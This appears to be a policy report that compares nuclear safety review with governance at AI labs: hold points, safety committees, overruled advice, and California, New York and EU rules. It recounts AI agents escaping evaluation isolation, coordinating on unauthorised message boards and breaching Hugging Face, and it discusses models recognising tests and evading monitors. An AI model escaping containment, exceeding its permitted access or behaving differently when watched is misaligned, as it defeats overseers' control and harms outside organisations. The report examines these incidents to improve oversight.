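On 7 July, staff had taken a compromised system offline and wanted to use it again, which was the clearest equivalent of a return to service at a nuclear plant. A hold point then might have prevented the attack, but only if the person in charge of it had been free to look beyond the list of repairs. An internal regulator would have asked whether the repairs were complete, whether anyone understood the cause, and whether the same thing had happened before.

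The answer to the first question is still not entirely clear. According to the technical report, evaluations resumed on 7 July, but the timeline in OpenAI's blog post lists the rebuilt package store under 8 July. The difference may just be imprecise dating.

The most useful question would probably have been whether it had happened before. One team had seen the message board in late May, and the responders had seen it on 27 June. As at Davis-Besse, different people had different clues, and a reviewer who collected earlier reports before agreeing to the restart could have put them together.

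The reviewer might also have realised that repairing the store was not enough, because wiping the first message board did not undo training that had already happened. OpenAI reports that the agents that built the second board came from a model trained while the first board and the internet access were available. Unauthorised communication had become more common during a training run that contributed to that model.

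The tasks had not changed either. The 898 ExploitGym tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and OpenAI found that these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board during the incident. A careful reviewer could have asked the team to leave those 198 tasks out until it understood why agents kept looking for help. This is partly hindsight, because OpenAI worked out the pattern only afterwards.

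A narrower hold point would not have helped. If the checklist had asked only whether the team had blocked the known routes, the reviewer would have ticked the box and the agents would still have found another route. Nobody could expect a reviewer to discover an unknown software flaw in a day or two.

A reviewer could more realistically have insisted on better monitoring. In a statement quoted by Not For Private Gain, OpenAI acknowledged that the monitors that read models' written reasoning "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". When OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity with its new monitoring system, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the point at which the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. This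 was a fairly easy test, because OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring of this kind of behaviour. The new system did not exist on 7 July, but somebody could have watched the agents closely for the first day.

A hold point would not have applied on 27 June, when the test was still running. OpenAI needed a rule that a serious alert stops the work until someone shows it can safely continue. The on-call staff seem to have assumed instead that the work could continue unless someone showed it was unsafe. OpenAI's new monitoring system stops work in this way for the most serious alerts.

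### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI initially stopped frontier models from generating output in its research clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools with internet access. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, it then reviewed the workloads one by one to decide which could safely resume. This is close to a return-to-service check, although OpenAI does not say whether the people who cleared a workload were independent of the team that ran it.

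Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the longer pauses in August were the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety. The company attributed its new safeguards to both the attack and Astra's cyber capabilities. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August, after setting new safety and security requirements.

Some of the new requirements are stricter for some models than for others. OpenAI requires expanded monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, it requires monitoring whenever the model uses tools, including outside training. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed for the monitored activity, which gives the company a good reason not to monitor every model to the same extent.

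The system worked better on 20 September, when the research model got past the network restrictions. Monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家.

Eight days after that breach, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation "before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". Several senior managers would review it, and each could veto the run. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* lists a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. The managers who own the run would be accountable for the safety case and for the response to any incident, and this would count in their performance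 reviews.

This is a stronger hold point than most nuclear sites have, because any one of several people can refuse, but it is less independent. Research leaders and the chief scientist presumably want the run to go ahead, so much depends on the head of safety, who also reports to management. Making the run's owners accountable for the safety case is still a good idea and fits ONR's view that managers remain responsible for safety even when others challenge them.

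The Indian Express pointed out that the guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to a model's internal or external use. By November, OpenAI required its teams to link every research job that runs agents to an approved safety case, according to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026). It is unclear who approves the safety case, or how much a team can change a job before it needs a new safety case.

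OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November) divides a model's life into three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. During research, OpenAI relies mostly on isolation and monitoring, and it believes developers should train frontier models without live internet access. As a model gets more access, OpenAI relies more on the model's own alignment.

The safety reviews between stages are compulsory, but OpenAI says only that the SAG "may" take part, which leaves it unclear when it does. At a nuclear site, the procedure for a hold point names the person who can release it. OpenAI could fix this by naming the reviewer for each stage and stating when the SAG must be involved.

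Reviews between stages also miss changes within a stage. Once a model is in internal use, employees can give it more access to the internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and infrastructure. OpenAI says it judges at each stage whether the protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access, but does not say that a later increase in access would trigger another review.

OpenAI's next proposal again focused on capability. On 30 November, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building systems more powerful than an agreed threshold, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). They would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist,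 has acknowledged that laboratories would struggle to compare their figures and that perplexity does not capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning, InfoCom reports. Perplexity also would not reflect a new tool, a deleted safeguard or a premature restart, since none of these changes how well the model predicts text.

### An illustrative grading for AI changes

The scale below is this report's own illustration, loosely based on the four categories that ONR gives its inspectors. No developer or regulator is known to use it.

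| Level | What the change could do if it went badly wrong and no other safeguard worked | Sign-off |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Help cause mass casualties, major damage to critical systems or loss of control over a model | Independent assessment, a named reviewer outside the research and product teams who must agree, and notice to a board committee in time for it to object |
| 2 | Seriously harm users or another organisation | Independent assessment, and a named reviewer outside the team who must agree |
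| 3 | Cause limited harm that the developer can quickly reverse | A second person's check, with written reasons for the level |
| 4 | Have no plausible effect on safety | The team's usual checks |

The grading scheme needs three more rules. A team cannot lower a change's level by pointing to a sandbox or monitor, unless that safeguard is well proven and the change clearly cannot affect it. The team must grade related small changes together, as one change. After an unexplained anomaly, the team must grade the whole activity it wants to restart, not just the repair.

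**The GPT-4o update** would be Level 2 rather than Level 3, even though OpenAI withdrew it within days, because the withdrawal could not undo anything a user had already done on the model's advice. An independent assessor would have had to record the testers' unease, and the product team would have had to answer it.

**The restart on 7 July** would be Level 1, because OpenAI was about to resume running highly capable models on hacking tasks without its usual safeguards. An engineer who graded only the repair might choose Level 3, since removing credentials and blocking routes makes a system safer. The team could not have lowered the level by citing the isolation around the agents, because agents had just broken through it.

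In the third test, an invented case, a team shortens the **system prompt of an internal coding agent** to save money and deletes an instruction to ask before using outside services. This change is Level 2 because the agent might then damage another company's systems. However, the team may edit the prompt several times a week, and a full assessment each time would create the sort of overload the Taskforce complained about. The company could instead agree on a list of instructions that nobody may delete without review, and a set of tests that every other edit must pass. An edit that only corrects spelling would then be Level 4.

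The scale works less well for training. An engineer can trace which systems a new pump connects to, but nobody can reliably predict everything that fine-tuning will change, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o. Developers should therefore treat a level chosen before testing as provisional and raise it if the tests produce unexpected results.

Too many changes could also end up in Level 1. A model like Astra could do enormous damage if nothing restrained it, so a literal reader could put almost any change to it there. The team has to ask how much danger the change adds, and a team in a hurry will be tempted to answer "very little". The company could discourage underestimates by having someone outside the team pick twenty Level 4 changes each month and check what they actually affected.

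## What happens when the reviewers are overruled?

Managers of a British nuclear site can reject their safety committee's advice, but they have to tell the regulator, ONR, and explain why. No known law or agreement requires OpenAI or Anthropic to tell a regulator when managers reject safety advice, so an outsider would probably find out only from a leak, a lawsuit or an embedded assessor.

### Why managers think twice before rejecting advice

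Licence Condition 13(10) applies as soon as a licensee *intends* to reject advice, so the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) should normally hear of it before the licensee acts. The licensee does not have to wait for a reply, but ONR's standard conditions require it to give notice in writing and to keep such documents for 30 years unless ONR approves a different period.

When a licensee rejects the committee's advice, the minutes of the board or management meeting that made the decision must record the reasons, according to the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Technical Inspection Guide* on LC 13. The committee's chair receives those reasons and passes them on to the members. The site's annual review should summarise the committee's advice and how the licensee responded.

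A manager who overrules the reviewers therefore has to write down a reason that people who know the subject will read. This takes an hour or two if the reason is good, but a manager who was merely irritated by the advice may find it easier to follow it than to justify rejecting it.

ONR separately receives the committee's minutes. If they contain advice that the site is plainly not following, and the site has not notified ONR of the rejection, an inspector can ask why. Failing to report a rejection breaches the licence, and ONR can prosecute, although rejecting advice is not an offence in itself.

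ONR can also act on the substance of the advice. It can refuse a consent the licensee needs, halt a modification or direct the licensee to reassess the safety case. Under LC 31, it can order the licensee to shut down any operation on the site, and the operation cannot restart without ONR's consent. The committee has none of these powers, but a manager who rejects its advice has to consider that ONR might use them.

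### One rejected piece of advice, step by step

In the invented example of the cooling pumps, the committee advised the licensee not to restart the reactor until every shift had practised handling a controller failure on the simulator, and the site director accepted. Suppose instead that he wants to restart now, when only four of the six shifts have practised, and train the other two within a fortnight. Those two shifts need nine more days to complete the practice.

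He first has to establish whether the committee's comment counts as advice. It does, because operators who mishandled a controller failure could lose cooling to the fuel. He must give notice even if he has followed most of the advice, because LC 13(10) covers rejection "in whole or in part".

He takes the question to a senior management meeting. The safety director thinks the committee is right, but the meeting supports the site director. His reason, recorded in the minutes, is that an experienced supervisor will join each untrained shift. The committee's chair sends this to the members, and one replies that the supervisor has not practised on the new controls either.

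The licensee sends ONR its notice the same day. An inspector reads it alongside the committee's minutes and asks for the staff roster, which shows that one of the untrained shifts will be running the reactor on the third night. ONR has specified under LC 30 that this reactor needs its consent to start up, and the inspector says consent is unlikely unless the roster changes. The site director rearranges the roster so that no shift runs the reactor before completing its training. ONR consents, and the reactor restarts a week earlier than the committee had advised.

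The director was partly right, since a shift that is not on duty does not need its training yet. A committee with a veto might have kept the reactor shut for nine days with little benefit to safety. But without the notice, ONR might not have looked at the roster.

The procedure has weaknesses. A director determined to hide the rejection could restart the reactor before the minutes reached ONR, though he would risk prosecution. The notice also achieves little if the inspector is too busy to read it or doesn't understand the subject. ONR does not seem to publish how often licensees reject advice. If they almost never do, managers may respect their committees, or the committees may have learned to avoid advice managers would reject.

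### Who would find out at OpenAI?

If OpenAI's chief executive overruled the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) could find out by asking for the records, and employees could ask for a summary of the SAG's recommendations. But OpenAI is not known to require anyone to notify the SSC of the rejection, so the committee might not know to ask.

Agreements that OpenAI made with two state attorneys general in October 2025 should prevent its managers from overruling the SSC itself. The attorneys general had leverage because OpenAI began as a charity. California supervises charitable assets held in the state. Delaware's attorney general represents the people a Delaware nonprofit is supposed to benefit, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Both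 attorneys general agreed not to object to OpenAI's restructuring in return for a list of commitments.

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) confirmed the SSC's power to halt releases. It also required OpenAI Group to sign a contract with the OpenAI Foundation that gives the SSC "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. OpenAI Group's charter requires its directors to consider only the mission on such issues, so they may not weigh shareholders' financial interests against it.

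OpenAI has to tell the attorneys general of California and Delaware about changes to this structure. California receives the SSC's contract, any important amendments, and advance notice of material changes to the SSC's authority. The Foundation must give 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control. Delaware gets advance notice of significant governance changes. Senior company staff must be available to meet California's lawyers every quarter, and members of one of the Foundation's committees must be available twice a year.

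California's terms do not require OpenAI to report when managers reject safety advice, or even when the SSC uses its powers, nor do the conditions listed by the Delaware Department of Justice. So OpenAI would have to tell California if it wanted to weaken the SSC's authority to delay models, but not if the SSC asked for a delay and then backed down under pressure. The meetings might reveal such a case if someone asked.

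The Foundation's board could also change the SSC's membership instead of overruling it. California's agreement bars the SSC's chair from OpenAI Group's board, but it does not set the committee's size or the other members' qualifications, and OpenAI does not have to give notice before replacing them. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign page critical of the company, nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on OpenAI Group's board. A board majority that found the SSC too cautious could presumably appoint more agreeable members. Delaware might count this as a significant change in governance, but OpenAI could argue that it was an ordinary appointment.

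OpenAI Group's other shareholders have less influence over the committee. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) explains that they can remove OpenAI Group directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. A director they remove could remain on the Foundation's board and the SSC.

### Who can enforce the agreements?

California's agreement is public, and the state can take a dispute over it to the San Francisco Superior Court. Neither side can end the agreement alone. Employees and members of the public are not parties to it.

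Not For Private Gain argues that the attorneys general could also intervene if the SSC failed to halt a dangerous release for commercial reasons, because the Foundation's directors have a legal duty to its mission. The commercial motive would be hard to prove. A director who wanted to protect revenue could say that an early release served the mission by giving people a useful product, and the SSC's discussions are confidential. The contract and the 2024 board document that define the SSC's powers are not public either, as Not For Private Gain complained in September 2026. The agreement also does not require OpenAI Group's annual public report to cover the SSC's decisions.

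The duty to consider only the mission applies to directors, but employees made many of the decisions before the Hugging Face attack. The duty did not directly bind the staff who resumed the cyber evaluations on 7 July. Their directors could have breached it only if the decision reached them, or perhaps if they had failed to make sure that such decisions reached them.

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued the Foundation and OpenAI Group on 16 November 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain its models. The first page cites state laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, so the case does not seem to depend mainly on the 2025 agreement. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking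 Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta wants a judge to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up any profits from the practices.

OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company for a challenge every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports and would keep engaging constructively with the attorney general.

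The two sides also disagree about how much OpenAI has disclosed. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that his office thinks the known attacks "may just be the tip of the iceberg". If the allegation is true, the 2025 agreement's promise of "timely information" did little to keep his office informed. Nuclear licensees must send ONR their committees' minutes whether or not anything has gone wrong, so ONR does not have to subpoena them.

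The lawsuit may make the SSC's position more awkward. The Foundation is supposed to oversee OpenAI Group, but the two are now defendants in the same case, and lawyers for both may prefer that directors write down as little criticism as possible.

### Who would find out at Anthropic?

Anthropic came closer to a rejection notice in version 2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) received reviewers' comments before a release, so they could have read any objection in time.

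However, the policy did not clearly require the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) to answer each objection, and it did not require them to send their decision to a regulator. Version 3 may have changed this procedure. The RSO did have to report serious breaches to the board, but an executive who considered the reviewers' advice and rejected it might not have breached anything.

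Anthropic has no charitable parent and no known agreement with an attorney general like OpenAI's. The public relies mainly on the company's Risk Reports and on METR. METR's embedded staff could discover that managers had overruled a colleague and publish this, subject to redactions, but they have no duty to look for such cases.

### What the AI laws require

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe the company's internal governance practices and how it reviews risk assessments before it releases a model or uses one extensively in-house. The law lets the company choose the reviewers. If the framework includes a review body, bypassing that body could bring a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

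A California developer must follow its own framework, much as LC 14 and LC 22 make a licensee follow its own procedures. But the developer can rewrite its framework without anyone's approval, so it could legally abolish an unwelcome review body. It would have to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

SB 53 also protects employees who report certain serious dangers. The largest developers must provide an anonymous internal channel, and their officers and directors must generally receive the reports at least every quarter. An overruled reviewer could use this channel to reach the board. But the reviewer has to make the report, whereas LC 13 requires the managers who reject the advice to report that they rejected it.

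New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and follows the California law closely. Developers must report serious safety incidents within 72 hours in New York and generally within 15 days in California. A decision to reject safety advice is not an incident under either law unless something then goes wrong.

The European Union's code of practice separates roles more clearly than any of the other texts. A signatory can meet its terms by making a board committee, or another suitable independent body, responsible for overseeing how the company manages the most serious risks. An executive who is not also in charge of research or product development should support and monitor that work. The company must also send the EU's AI Office a report on each model, explaining how it decided to go ahead and whether input from outside evaluators informed the decision. An official who reads the report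 carefully might notice that the company had overruled an outsider, but the code does not specifically require the company to report advice from its own reviewers.

Other measures rely on outsiders. Illinois's SB 315 requires audits from 2028. In California, SB 813 covers independent organisations that verify AI systems, and AB 1405 covers auditors. An auditor could discover that managers had ignored their reviewers, but probably months later and only if somebody had kept a record. OpenAI now supports this approach, at least in principle. *OpenAI Report Card* notes that after the Hugging Face attack the company asked California's governor to add independent audits and shutdown controls to SB 53.

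The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* describes it as a statement of principles that commits the companies to "robust internal controls". Press accounts also mention an external auditor and a board committee. OpenAI and Anthropic already have board committees on safety, so the committee provision may not change much at either company.

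| Rule | Does it require a review body? | Does it fix the membership? | Must the company report overruled advice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LC 13 (UK nuclear sites) | Yes | At least seven people, one of them independent | Yes, to ONR, with reasons |
| OpenAI's agreement with California | Yes, the SSC | Only that the chair must stay off OpenAI Group's board | No |
| SB 53 (California) | No; the company describes its own governance | No | No |
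| EU code of practice | Oversight by a board committee or similar body | No, but it separates risk monitoring from research and product work | No, but the company must explain its decision to go ahead |
| RAISE Act (New York) | No; similar to SB 53 | No | No |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Audits from 2028; no internal body known | None known | None known |
| SB 813 (California) | Concerns outside verifiers | No internal body known | None known |
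| AB 1405 (California) | Concerns outside auditors | No internal body known | None known |
| White House accord | A board committee, voluntarily | None known | None known |

### Advice or a veto?

No regulator licenses AI developers as ONR licenses nuclear sites. If the SSC could only advise, it would have nobody to turn to when it failed to persuade the people who want to launch a model, so OpenAI has good reason to give it a veto. The chair's testimony that the committee formally requested two delays suggests that this power is real.

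However, a veto can make it unclear who is responsible. After a disaster, management could point to the SSC's clearance, and the SSC could say it relied on management's evidence. OpenAI might answer that the SSC only has the power to stop a launch, and that the chief executive still has to decide to go ahead. California's agreement makes this harder to argue, because it calls the power an approval right.

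Committee members may also be reluctant to use a veto. The SSC can ask for a safeguard without stopping a release, but management has to treat its demands as binding, and a member who is only 30% sure that a test was inadequate might hesitate to delay a very valuable product. An adviser can raise the same doubt much more easily. In the reactor example, the committee could give cautious advice because the director was free to propose something better.

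The Foundation's finances could add to the reluctance. It will receive extra shares if OpenAI Group's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years, and Not For Private Gain warns that this could bias the SSC towards speed. ONR has no shares in the sites it regulates. But regulators can also give way to commercial pressure, as when the regulator at Davis-Besse let the plant run past its original inspection deadline.

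A company can also weaken an internal veto. A licensee needs ONR's approval to change its committee's terms of reference, but OpenAI only has to notify California of a material change to the SSC's authority. The agreement says that the SSC will keep its power to halt releases, so abolishing that power would presumably be a breach. OpenAI could more easily narrow what counts as a release or a safety issue, and outsiders might not notice because they have not seen the contract.

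An advisory committee needs a regulator that can judge whether managers had a good reason to reject its advice. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation employs nuclear inspectors who can make that judgment. California's agreement with OpenAI lets the attorney general hire experts at the OpenAI Foundation's expense, but only to review certain corporate transactions. If OpenAI notified his office that it had rejected its Safety Advisory Group's advice about a cyber evaluation, his lawyers might struggle to tell whether the rejection mattered.

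OpenAI could keep the SSC's veto and also adopt the rejection notice. Managers who rejected the SAG's advice would have to write down their reasons and send them to the SSC before acting. This would take very little work, and the notices would show the SSC's part-time members which decisions most needed their attention.

The company's lawyers might well object to putting reasons for rejecting safety advice in writing, since an attorney general who sued the company could use them as evidence. Managers might then press the SAG to call its advice a suggestion, so that they never had to reject it formally. Nuclear managers face the same temptation, but ONR reads their committee's minutes. To provide a similar check at OpenAI, the SSC would need to read the SAG's minutes.

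## Where does the comparison break down?

Even if OpenAI and Anthropic copied every nuclear arrangement, approval from their reviewers would mean less than approval at a nuclear site. Nobody can yet calculate the risk of an AI catastrophe, models can sometimes detect when they are being tested, and if one company stops, a rival may continue. Even an excellent reviewer could not overcome these problems. Fast releases, the shortage of independent experts and the need for secrecy also make review harder to organise, but a company could deal with these if it wanted to.

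### Nobody can calculate the risk

ONR inspectors can compare a site's accident risk with published figures. They treat the risk as unacceptable if accidents at the site give someone living nearby more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying each year, and as broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. For accidents that kill 100 or more people, the corresponding figures are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million a year.

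The figures have no legal force of their own. ONR (2026) proposes to call them "risk indicators" instead of "numerical targets", so that operators understand they guide where inspectors should spend their time. The draft keeps the accident figures above but raises the radiation figure that Fingleton criticised, from 0.02 to 0.1 millisieverts a year. According to ONR's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026), the final version was due in December 2026.

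Engineers estimate the risk of an accident by working out how it could unfold and how often each step would happen. Suppose a plant loses its main cooling once in 100 years, the backup pumps then fail one time in 1,000, and the building fails to contain the radioactive material one time in 100. Multiplying these gives one serious release in 10 million years. An assessor can check the pump figure against test records and ask whether the failures are independent. If a single electrical fault would disable both the pumps and the containment in one of every 10,000 cooling losses, the estimate becomes one release in about 900,000 years.

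An AI assessor has nothing like the pump's test records. Buhl and colleagues' illustrative safety case also sets a numerical goal, but there is no agreed way to show that a real model meets it. Multiplying probabilities could be badly misleading, because a model trying to evade its monitor would act when it expected the monitor to miss it.

Deciding whether a model has crossed a capability threshold can be difficult. Anthropic (2026) found that its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

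Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, said in an NPR interview that there is no settled science of how to develop AI safely and that each company weighs the evidence a little differently (WBOI, *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns*). Christiano personally estimates a 4% chance of losing control of AI within a year, and nobody has a calculation that would show he is wrong. His figure is 4,000 times the yearly risk that ONR treats as unacceptable for an accident with 100 deaths, although the two are not really comparable because his covers the whole industry and ONR's covers one site.

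ONR also regulates some places where the risk is poorly understood, such as old British nuclear waste stores with incomplete records of their contents. It judges these case by case and considers how uncertain the risk is. ONR's draft *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026) lets inspectors who are unsure of the risk concentrate on the hazard, meaning how much harm the material could do. Reviewers of AI could do the same, but they would find the hazard harder to judge than ONR's inspectors do, because AI is less well understood than plutonium and may gain new abilities.

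Without a risk figure, reviewers can still find bad arguments, as METR did when it criticised Anthropic's staff survey, but they can't certify that the remaining risk is below a given level.

### A model may recognise the test

A pump cannot distinguish a test from an emergency, but an AI model may learn to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it. Some cars have also behaved differently in tests, but because engineers programmed them to. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution only while they lasted.

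In 2025 researchers found that leading models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use much better than chance, though not quite as well as people. That year Anthropic also found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes wrote that it was probably in a test. When researchers suppressed the internal signals linked to this recognition, the model misbehaved somewhat more often in some tests.

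OpenAI found that a model was far less likely to attack the computers around it when it ran with ChatGPT's normal prompt and software. This suggests that a model's behaviour in one setting can be a very poor guide to its behaviour in another, although OpenAI was not measuring whether the model recognised a test.

In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, effective July 2026), the company expects to keep showing that its models will not commit serious sabotage, but does not guarantee this because models may get better at detecting and manipulating tests. A reactor does not help write its own safety case, but Anthropic warns that AI systems may eventually do much of the research behind a risk assessment, and that reviewers would then have to consider whether those systems had tampered with the evidence.

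One remedy is to check behaviour outside the test. Researchers caught Volkswagen by measuring emissions on ordinary roads. AI assessors can examine records of a model's real work inside the company, as Apollo plans to do at OpenAI, or look inside the model for signs that it recognises a test. The records are less useful for detecting rare dangers, because a model may not yet have had a good opportunity to do serious harm.

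A failed test is still strong enough evidence for a reviewer to stop a release, but a passed test is much weaker evidence that the release is safe.

### When a rival goes ahead anyway

Under the first version of its policy, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic dropped that general commitment on 24 February 2026.

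Anthropic's main reason for dropping its promise to pause dangerous AI development was that a pause by one company might make the world less safe. It argued that the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and that a responsible company that fell behind would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that the company saw little sense in "unilateral commitments…if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

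Anthropic gave three other reasons: the ambiguous test results made it hard to persuade other companies and governments to act, the US government was prioritising competitiveness and growth, and the company might be unable to meet its strictest requirements alone. The research organisation RAND had judged that protecting a model against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

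Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that could largely automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. If it has a clear lead, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risks, or until it no longer believes its lead is significant. If all its relevant competitors can make such an argument, it will wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. In other cases it would "strongly consider" a pause.

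Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who described the old approach as "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Ulysses had himself tied to the mast because he knew he would want to steer towards the rocks when he heard the Sirens. A hold point at a nuclear site also binds managers in advance, since they agree to it before they face the cost of a delay. An Anthropic reviewer who found a required safeguard missing could point to the rule under the old policy, but under the new one a manager can agree that it is missing and reply that rivals will go ahead anyway.

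That reply is stronger for some dangers than for others. Terrorists who want help with a weapon can use whichever model has the weakest safeguards, so one company's restraint may prevent little. But a company can keep its own model from escaping by not running it, whatever its rivals do.

ONR can consider a similar argument when it decides whether to enforce a rule, because delaying work at one site may increase the risk at another. But ONR regulates all the sites and does not profit from any of them, whereas Anthropic is judging its own case.

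Anthropic normally leaves approval of a Risk Report to its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO). But if a comparison with rivals plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. This gives the trustees a veto they did not have under version 2 of the policy, probably when commercial pressure is greatest. However, the RSO interprets the policy, so may be the one who decides whether the comparison played a "major role".

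Companies can still stop for a while, as OpenAI did in August. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had also moved resources to safety. On 30 November, Anthropic announced its six-week training delay and also paused the general release of new advanced models (Scripps News, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Anthropic had gone public only 11 days earlier, and *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company's shares jumped on the news. Share prices move for many reasons, but investors evidently did not see a short delay as a disaster. Neither company has shown that it would accept a year's delay while rivals continued.

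Critics also hold Anthropic partly responsible for the competition it cites. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's attempt to lead by example encourages other companies to race towards superintelligence as well as to copy its safety practices. In his view, this is a bad trade-off because those practices are still woefully inadequate.

Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the danger depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold back a model when something looks wrong. A safety committee can help make its own developer more willing, but it has no power over a competitor. Scripps News reports that Amodei now wants the law to require testing by government agencies or outside organisations, a requirement that would also apply to his rivals.

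### Releases come weeks apart

ONR expects a licensee and the person writing each nuclear safety committee paper to agree when it will be ready. Waiting for the next committee meeting matters little if new pumps will take months to arrive.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks apart in September 2026. Its policy allows an outside reviewer 30 days to comment on a Risk Report, so a review that began with the first release could have finished after the second. Anthropic avoids this by publishing the reports every three to six months instead of with each model. It adds a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed.

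The nuclear procedure for urgent proposals would be a bad model for launches, because ONR does not allow a licensee to use it for commercial convenience. It would suit cases where a company needs to make a system safer quickly. For example, OpenAI could cut off its agents' internet access after a quick consultation and explain the decision to the full committee afterwards.

A committee could approve a range of models for launch in advance. Anthropic suggests that a single analysis might cover a broad category of models. For example, the committee might agree that models below a certain capability, with listed tools and safeguards, can launch after standard tests, and then discuss only models outside those limits. This would save many meetings, but it relies on tests that can show which models are within the limits.

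AI developers also choose how fast they work. Construction can't go faster than concrete sets, but a developer can hold back a finished model for another month. Scripps News reports that Anthropic plans to wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones, and a safety committee could review the model during that time.

### Few experts have no ties

Anthropic wants outside reviewers who understand how tests for dangerous capabilities can mislead. The reviewers must have no financial interest in the company, and no relative, partner or housemate who works there. These rules are stricter about personal relationships than ONR's written test, but looser about income. Anthropic's example of an unsuitable reviewer is a team whose success depends "entirely" on Anthropic and similar companies, so a team that earns most of its money from them might still qualify.

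Anthropic's stock-market listing complicates the rule on financial interests. A reviewer's pension fund may now buy Anthropic shares without the reviewer choosing them. Anthropic will probably have to exempt such funds, or it could lose good reviewers over trivial holdings.

Anthropic admits there are "no well-established organizations" for this kind of review. METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a mistake in its methods could affect the reviews of both companies. More funding and training should eventually help. Anthropic can also divide the work, because its July revision lets different reviewers examine different sections of a report. A biologist could then assess the section on biological weapons without being an expert on how models deceive people.

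### Confidential work can still have reviewers

Defence work is the best reply to the objection that AI companies have too many secrets for outside review. ONR includes relevant defence facilities in its framework for judging risk. The Atomic Weapons Establishment, which makes Britain's nuclear warheads, has licensed sites at Aldermaston and Burghfield, so LC 13 requires it to have a nuclear safety committee with an independent member. The members presumably need security clearance, but they can still review the work.

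The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) has only limited oversight of defence sites, since it does not regulate warhead design. A separate Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator oversees parts of the defence programme, and the UK government plans to merge it into ONR while protecting national security. Outsiders cannot easily judge how well reviewers at these sites challenge safety decisions, so the sites are evidence that confidential review is possible but not that it works well.

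Anthropic promises to show outside reviewers its Risk Reports with almost nothing removed, and the reviewers can tell readers whether a redaction conceals something important. At least 200 employees see the full report. Before July, all staff with regular clearance were supposed to see it. The change may protect sensitive information as the company grows, but it also leaves fewer people in a position to object.

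### Stopping a clinical trial

Many large drug trials have a data monitoring committee of doctors and statisticians from outside the company testing the drug. During the trial, the committee can compare patients who receive the drug with those who do not, usually before the company sees the results. The committee can recommend stopping the trial, but the company decides whether to stop it.

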